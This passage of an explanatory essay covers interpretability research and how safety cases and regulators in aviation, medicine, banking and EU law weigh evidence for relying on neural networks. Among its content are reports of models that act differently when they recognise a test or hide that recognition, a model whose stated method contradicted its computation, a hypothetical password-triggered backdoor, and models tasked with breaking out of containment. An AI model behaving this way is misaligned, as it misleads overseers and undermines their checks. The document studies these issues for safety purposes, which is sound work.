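Deleting $v$ is an intervention in Woodward's sense, made inside the network. It could distinguish two explanations that she could not distinguish by covering the ward labels, because she cannot cover up the film's contrast. But the test depends on her choice of $v$. If the old scanner was in the emergency department, $v$ might partly track severe illness, and deleting it would then damage a sound network too.

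### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete explanation is of a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers return to 0 after 112, much as hours start again on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

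It does this by turning numbers into angles. The network places a number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and stores the position as a cosine and a sine. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, it combines them using the identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\,\cos y-\sin x\,\sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine, which together give the position of $a+b$. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

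$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one wave, the correct answer would score 1 and its closest rival 0.998, so small errors could put the rival ahead. With five waves of equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6, because all five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

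Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by replacing and deleting parts of the network. Of the 512 units in its main layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula at one of the five frequencies. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the network's already tiny error measure by 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five waves from the output made the error much larger, whereas deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in which the layer stores the cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing.

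The explanation also accounted for a puzzling pattern in training called grokking. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then rose suddenly. By tracking the five waves, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular mechanism had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. A held-out test would have shown almost no progress while the mechanism was forming. However, they identified the waves in the finished network and had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

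This explanation comes close to meeting all the conditions for supporting reliance. It is true of the network as far as the interventions can show, it covers every possible input, and it has survived tests that rival explanations would probably have failed. But nobody needs it to rely on the network, because a computer can check all 12,769 input pairs in moments. There are far too many possible images and sentences to check this way, and Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual effort even for one small network with one mechanism.

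An explanation of one network also may not apply to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found a different algorithm, named "pizza", in other networks trained on the same task. These networks take the midpoint between two points on the circle. When the points are nearly opposite, the midpoint lies close to the centre and the signal is weak. Testers can use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart even when every answer is correct. A single network can also contain several algorithms working in parallel.

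### Tracing steps in a large model

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes a method for larger models. The researchers train a replacement for some of a language model's layers, built from features that people can recognise more easily, and run a prompt through the modified model. They then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the answer, and draw the main steps for that one prompt as an attribution graph. Anything the replacement fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error.

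*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released to the public. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model activated features for "Texas" as an intermediate step, which then led to "Austin". Such a graph is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a model that had memorised the answer to the whole question would probably have been unaffected.

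Another graph concerned the sum 36 + 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school, with a carried 1, which contradicted the graph.

The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even on short prompts, a graph captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of its contents may come from the replacement rather than the model. A graph for one prompt can be good evidence about that answer, but it does not cover the range of inputs on which people will rely on the model.

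### Turning an explanation into a proof

If an explanation captures a real mechanism, it should make a network's performance easier to prove. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. If the list has four numbers between 0 and 63, running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists proves how accurate it is without any knowledge of the mechanism. A proof can instead use the fact that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. These steps can be checked on a few numbers at a time, and there are only about 262,000 ordered combinations of three. This proof is shorter, but it has to assume the worst about anything it does not check exactly.

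*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme. A program $V$ takes the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, so that

$$V(\theta,E)\ \le\ \text{accuracy}(\theta).$$

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. With a bad explanation, though, the program cannot rule out many errors, so the guaranteed accuracy is low. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by this bound on accuracy, whereas the weakness of heat maps was that people judged them by whether they looked sensible. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also found evidence, which they call preliminary, that more understanding gave shorter proofs.

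The networks were far simpler than a working language model, and the proofs did not lead to major new insight into them. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors without any pattern accumulate. Every explanation simplifies, and each simplification may be slightly off. If there are 100 errors of size $\varepsilon$, a proof must allow for a total of $100\varepsilon$ in case they are all in the same direction. If they are random and independent, the typical total is only about $10\varepsilon$.

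### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, takes this approach and calls such estimates heuristic arguments. It is particularly interested in failures that testers would never see. The hospital already needs 300,000 films without a miss to check its target for severe pneumonia, and checking for rarer failures would take proportionally more. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network's weights.

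A heuristic argument could estimate the failure rate of a network from a calculation like the following. A simplified unit adds 100 numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network fails if the sum exceeds 60. If the numbers vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so 60 is six standard deviations above the mean and the probability of failure is about one in a billion. Testing would take about a billion inputs, on average, to find one failure, but the calculation takes one line. If the numbers are always equal, the sum has a standard deviation of 100 and the network fails 27% of the time. A heuristic argument therefore depends on an accurate account of how the parts of a network vary together.

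*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives results for plain layered networks. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its cumulants, which are numbers such as the mean and variance that describe a distribution's shape. For example, if a unit's sum is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the unit replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is

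$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

The method never runs the network on an input. It beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the outcome became rarer.

But these networks were untrained, and their random weights kept them close to the easy case, in which the numbers vary almost independently. Training makes the numbers depend on one another. There is some evidence from trained networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

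ARC conjectures that this is true in general. Its matching sampling principle, as *Competing with sampling* summarises it, is that some procedure based on a network's structure can always estimate at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing, given enough advice about that structure. Even if the conjecture is true, somebody still has to find the advice, and it need not make sense to a person, because ARC is looking for complete explanations that an algorithm can use. Such an explanation might justify relying on a network without helping anyone understand it.

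An accurate estimate would still apply only to a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret 64-bit password. A heuristic argument could treat the password as random and estimate the chance of misbehaviour at one in $2^{64}$ per random input, even though no search would find the password. An attacker who knew the password could trigger the misbehaviour every time. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, calls its programme an ambitious bet.

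### Unexplained remainders and rival explanations

The most basic doubt about explanations of large trained models is how much they leave out. Before attribution graphs, many researchers relied on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when a language model ran on the rewritten activity of a single layer, it usually predicted text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The drop in performance looked small on the scale that researchers normally used, so a list that missed half of the features could have seemed nearly complete. Methods have changed since then, but the same comparison would be a fair test of any explanation based on a substitute for the original network.

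The features were also less clear than they had seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams extracted different features from the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. If two lists of features reproduce a model's activity equally well, researchers cannot tell from that alone which list, if either, describes the parts the model uses. They would need to test interventions for which the two lists predict different results.

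Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* takes the more optimistic view that the original units were readable all along. It argues that weak tools and flaws in one old image classifier, InceptionV1, misled early researchers. Almost none of the units in that classifier's last layer seemed interpretable. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. He also thinks researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network directly rather than through a substitute. Labeling each unit would still leave them to explain how the units combine.

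Interventions can mislead too. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, deleting either one may change very little, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters. For example, an X-ray network might detect the old scanner from both contrast and sharpness. An engineer who deleted the pattern for contrast would see no drop in accuracy and might conclude that the network doesn't rely on the scanner.

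### Showing that a harmful mechanism is absent

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability would help set limits on the errors a model could make, so that people could use the model where even a few mistakes are unacceptable. Setting such limits is much harder than finding a fault, because it requires an explanation that rules faults out.

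An incomplete search still provides some evidence, and how much depends on how often it would find a fault that was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its network has a dangerous shortcut. It uses a method that would find the shortcut a quarter of the time and never raises false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to

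$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75+0.9}\approx 8\%.$$

A method that would find the shortcut nine times in ten would reduce the probability to about 1%.

Researchers can measure this detection rate by planting faults. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a model that its makers had trained to misbehave. AI agents investigated the model, and those with a new tool for translating its internal activity into text did better than those without it. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, so this method may overestimate the detection rate for real faults.

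### The change of priorities

The two best-known industrial teams have turned away from complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence. Researchers could suppress that model's awareness of being tested by using simple differences between patterns of activity, much like the engineer's $v$, without explaining the whole mechanism.

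Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding how models work, but now favoured research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and the need for partial explanations had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Investigators also want to know what led models to take unwanted actions, such as attacking real computer systems.

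Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitors for its working models. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, one network turns a list of activity values into a description, and another tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could contain enough information to recover the values and still include false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. One finding came from an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

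Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The translator is itself a pair of opaque networks, and the case for trusting it rests largely on its track record. Before using one on its X-ray network, a hospital would have to test it on films where covering labels or deleting features had already shown what the network relied on.

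## How engineers and regulators combine the evidence

By this point the hospital could have a test on 2,000 films, results from several scanners, an experiment with covered ward labels and a proof about small changes to a few films. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence is enough for a particular use. Engineers in older safety-critical industries set out such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and banks have their own rules for combining evidence, and some require much more explanation than others.

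### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases spread in Britain after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. A public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore platform submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator knows the platform's hazards better than an inspector does, so the operator should argue that it is safe and the regulator should check that argument for flaws.

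A safety case begins with a claim, for example that the crew could escape from a fire. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test of the fire doors, can support each one directly. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claims. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. The X-ray network's 95% score is accurate evidence about the first hospital, but a plan to replace the scanner is a defeater for the claim that the network will do as well next year.

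In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification of the trained model, and deployment. At each stage the developers write one piece of the argument and collect the evidence for it.

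### A short case for the X-ray network

Suppose the hospital wants to use the network to decide which films a radiologist reads first. A radiologist will still read every film, so the main danger is that a patient with severe pneumonia waits too long. The hospital decides that at most one such patient in 200 may wait more than four hours. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The first stage of AMLAS turns this limit for the whole system into a limit for the network. Radiologists read flagged films within an hour, and one in ten of the other films waits more than four hours. If the network misses a share $m$ of severe pneumonias, the hospital needs

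$$m \times 0.10 \le 0.005, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le 5\%.$$

In the second stage, the developers write measurable requirements. The network must miss no more than 5% of severe pneumonias in adults, on each of the hospital's scanners. It must also flag no more than a fifth of all films, because a network that flagged every film would miss no pneumonias but would leave the queue as it was. In its original test the network missed 40 of 200 pneumonias, so the developers lower the score at which it flags a film and accept more false alarms.

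The third stage concerns the data, which should be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers need films from every scanner, with checked diagnoses, and a separate verification set that the people training the network have not seen. If one film in a hundred shows a severe pneumonia, they must search about 30,000 stored films to find 300. In the fourth stage they train the network and record their choices. In the fifth, a separate team runs it on the 300 films and finds that it misses seven. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 4.3%, which meets the requirement. The last stage is to check that the network works the same way on the hospital's computers and to set up monitoring.

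The reviewers then look for defeaters. One reviewer asks how the seven misses were spread across the scanners. Of the 300 films, 60 came from a portable scanner, and all seven misses were among them, so the miss rate on that scanner was about 12%. The hospital could use the network only on films from the other scanners. But it would be choosing this restriction after seeing the results, so it would need new films from those scanners to confirm that the network is good enough on them.

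Another reviewer worries that the network relies on the printed ward labels, which the hospital plans to change. To address this doubt, the case includes an explanation of the network based on the experiment with covered labels.

A third defeater is that radiologists who come to trust the flags may leave unflagged films until later. If the share of those films waiting more than four hours rose from 10% to 25%, then up to $4.3\% \times 0.25 \approx 1.1\%$ of patients with severe pneumonia could wait too long, about twice the limit, even though the network performed as well as before. The hospital can only detect this by measuring waiting times after installation.

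### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers try instead to show how the system could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or instructions, with hardly any data on whether the method works.

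Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Shortly before, the manufacturer had completed a safety case that failed to identify the danger properly. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record had made the people who wrote the safety case less careful.

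Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to this kind of criticism in 2020 with a method called Assurance 2.0. Its users must search for defeaters, record each one, and say either how they answered it or why they accept the remaining doubt. They must also ask how much more probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The engineer made this comparison with the ward labels. It exposes evidence that only looks supportive, such as many heat maps.

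These rules make bias harder to hide, but the people who list the defeaters may still leave out an important one. They can reduce this risk by drawing on lists compiled by others, such as those in UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. It contains long lists of hazards that developers must consider, many of them based on earlier failures. Independent review can also help, but it is not always done well. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had not done its job properly. A reviewer needs access to the system, enough time, and the power to stop the project.

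Safety cases are now used for general-purpose AI too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced, and describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before outside release. OpenAI combines several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. An incident in July 2026 involving the AI platform Hugging Face convinced the company that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. It now also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of their containment, which is close to what Leveson recommended.

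The hardest claim to support in such a safety case is probably that a model will behave in use as it did in tests, since some models act differently when they recognise a test. The review is also largely internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company does sometimes refuse a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought that OpenAI's earlier proposal for safety cases covering the training of new models would be a very large improvement if fully carried out, but was not sure that it would be enough.

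### Aviation: both, up to a limit

Aviation regulators have traditionally approved software by checking how people wrote it. Engineers write down what the software must do, divide this into more detailed requirements, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can then see that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra. Tests must also exercise every part of the code, because untested code may do something nobody intended. For example, if a program contains the instruction "when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, sound the alarm", the tests must include cases that trigger the alarm and cases that don't.

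Neither check works for learned weights. No requirement corresponds to a particular weight of the X-ray network, so a reviewer cannot trace the weights back to requirements. The rule about testing every part becomes far too easy to satisfy. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

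EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes an approach it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the network meets its requirements, generalises well enough and is robust. Developers trace the installed version back to the training run that produced it, and record where the data came from and how they labelled and selected them. They test the network on independent data, then check that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

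All of this depends on the operational design domain, the written list of conditions in which the system is meant to work. EASA wants one list for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the network. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, the first list might specify daylight approaches to paved runways, and the second might specify the height of the sun and the amount of dirt on the lens. Developers use the detailed list to choose training data, and later to notice when an aircraft has left the conditions they planned for. EASA gives no further guidance on how to define these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method.

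EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data than in development. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet this objective with both tests and theory. Because the theoretical bounds are still so loose, applicants will usually have to rely almost entirely on tests.

Explanations are also part of the evidence. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the needs of two groups. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want a detailed account of the system's inner workings so that they can find its limits, spot bias in the data or reconstruct an accident. Pilots and air traffic controllers want information they can use immediately. For example, a pilot with ten seconds to respond to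 a warning may need to know that it came from a camera facing the sun, but has no use for a diagram of the network's circuits.

EASA accepts that it may be impossible to understand a network well enough to meet all these objectives. The applicant then has to reduce the remaining risk in another way, for instance with a simple monitor that can take over from the network. So a missing explanation makes approval more demanding but does not automatically rule a system out.

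The concept paper is stricter about where networks may be used. Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, in which the data have no labels, only at level D. Engineers can sometimes assign a component a less demanding level because the surrounding design limits the damage it can do, but EASA does not allow this for parts of a machine-learning component. For now, these rules mostly exclude machine learning from functions subject to the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, however good the tests or explanations are.

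The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, got the FAA to agree on a way to approve a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes every decision. It submitted the network's design and operational design domain, a description of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA has told the industry that it wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, how confident one can be in its outputs, how sensitive they are to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. It worries that an international standard now in preparation overemphasizes the development process.

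That standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to let a manufacturer satisfy both regulators with one set of evidence. Its drafters considered AMLAS, among other methods. The committee has had trouble finishing it. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and publication was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learned from labelled data and do not change in use, and only up to level C.

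European law is also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed general rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a new version of its concept paper in June, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Applicants today therefore work with draft guidance and case-by-case agreements.

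### Medical devices: mainly test results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more heavily on performance. The maker of a program that reads X-rays must state the program's purpose and show how well it performs, often with separate results for different groups of patients and types of equipment. The FDA encourages companies to describe how a model works and where it fails, but it has authorised many image-reading networks whose internal workings nobody can explain. This approach is roughly London's position, and it suits a field where people can usually check a network's answer against a later diagnosis.

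Updates are harder to fit into this system because a retrained network is, strictly speaking, a new one. Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, a company lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a later version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without a new application. For example, the maker of the X-ray network might get advance permission to add new scanners, provided the network misses no more than 5% of severe pneumonias on each.

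If a plan for updating a network allows each version to be up to two percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to two points, though a version that is slightly worse than it seems can still pass by chance.

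In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on the credibility of AI models. It covers models that companies use to support decisions about drugs, not devices, but it clearly explains how the FDA thinks about evidence. Under the guidance, a model is credible if the evidence justifies trusting its performance in a particular context of use. The company first judges the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be, and then plans tests to match that risk.

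In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which participants in a trial can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model alone would decide. In another, a model uses images to check whether vials contain enough of a drug. A wrong dose could also be dangerous, but the manufacturer measures samples independently before releasing a batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

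American law does give explanation a special role in one part of medicine. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. A program that cites the guideline and test results behind its advice may qualify for this exemption. Programs that analyse medical images do not, so the makers of the X-ray network could not avoid FDA regulation by adding heat maps. That seems wise, given the experiments in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

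### The EU AI Act: performance for users, reasons for those affected

The European Union's AI Act covers many fields. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or help select job applicants. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their working life. It mentions adversarial examples and corrupted training data among the threats developers should address. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, but the developer must choose suitable measures and state the results in the instructions for use.

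Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide information such as the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could lead to harm, most of which a good test report would contain. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A developer could probably satisfy much of Article 13 by thoroughly documenting an opaque network's performance.

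Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can also ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If a bank used such a system to refuse someone a loan, telling them that its network is right 95% of the time would not be enough.

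The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety law, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's requirements apply to aircraft through separate aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

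### Banking: from theory to interpretability or benchmarks

Banks use models to set interest rates, estimate losses and detect fraud. From 2011, American regulators expected banks to check each important model for "conceptual soundness" as well as compare its predictions with results. A reviewer had to ask whether the design, assumptions and choice of variables made sense given research and accepted practice. This test was close to asking why the model should work, and it was hard to apply to deep networks because nobody chooses the features they use.

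The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, in agreement with two other regulators. One of them, the OCC (2026), withdrew its own version of the 2011 guidance and an older bulletin on credit scoring. The new text keeps conceptual soundness, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. But it says that examining a model's theory may not always be practical, and suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives.

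Explaining single outputs and comparing a model with a second one both provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Explanation methods often disagree, and the Federal Reserve does not say which ones are acceptable, so a bank could pick the one that makes its model look sensible. Two models trained on loans from ten years of steady growth may agree perfectly and both fail in the next recession.

The new guidance is also less strict in other ways. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsound practices. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, so each bank has to decide how to control those systems, even though they are the hardest to test.

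Within these limits, the Federal Reserve still wants both kinds of evidence, and how much it wants depends on the model's purpose and the money at stake. It also expects "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. This is much the same remedy as for biased safety cases.

A customer's claim to an explanation has a different basis. American law on equal access to credit requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. An applicant may want those reasons to correct a mistake in the file, improve the next application or find out whether the lender discriminated.

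### What makes a regulator ask for an explanation

Higher stakes increase the demand for every kind of evidence, and explanation does not replace tests when the stakes are highest. EASA will not accept a network for a level A function just because its mechanism is very well explained. A low-risk tool may need neither a long test nor an explanation if someone checks its work. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but that a tool should need approval if its outputs go unchecked into safety-related work. The FDA's vials are a similar case.

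Testing is also much easier in some fields than in others. A hospital can collect 300 cases of severe pneumonia from its archives, but a bank may have data from only one or two recessions. When a model's main danger lies in conditions that occur once a decade, the relevant sample size is the number of recessions rather than the number of loans. The case for relying on the model then has to rest more on reasons for expecting it to keep working. This probably helps explain why bank regulators have long asked about conceptual soundness while the FDA has been content with good results. EASA faces both situations. It can demand extensive tests within a declared operational design domain, but it also wants developers to understand the network well enough to find the limits of that domain.

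Finally, some people need an explanation that no test could provide, however reliable the network is. An investigator wants to know why one aircraft crashed, and a refused applicant wants to know what to contest. The law may therefore require an explanation that does nothing to justify reliance on the network, and regulators who want evidence of reliability must ask for more. EASA's definition comes closest to doing this, because it requires the information to be reliable as well as understandable. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation to be clear and meaningful but sets no test of its faithfulness, so an organisation could give an applicant a readable list of reasons that had little to do with what its network computed.
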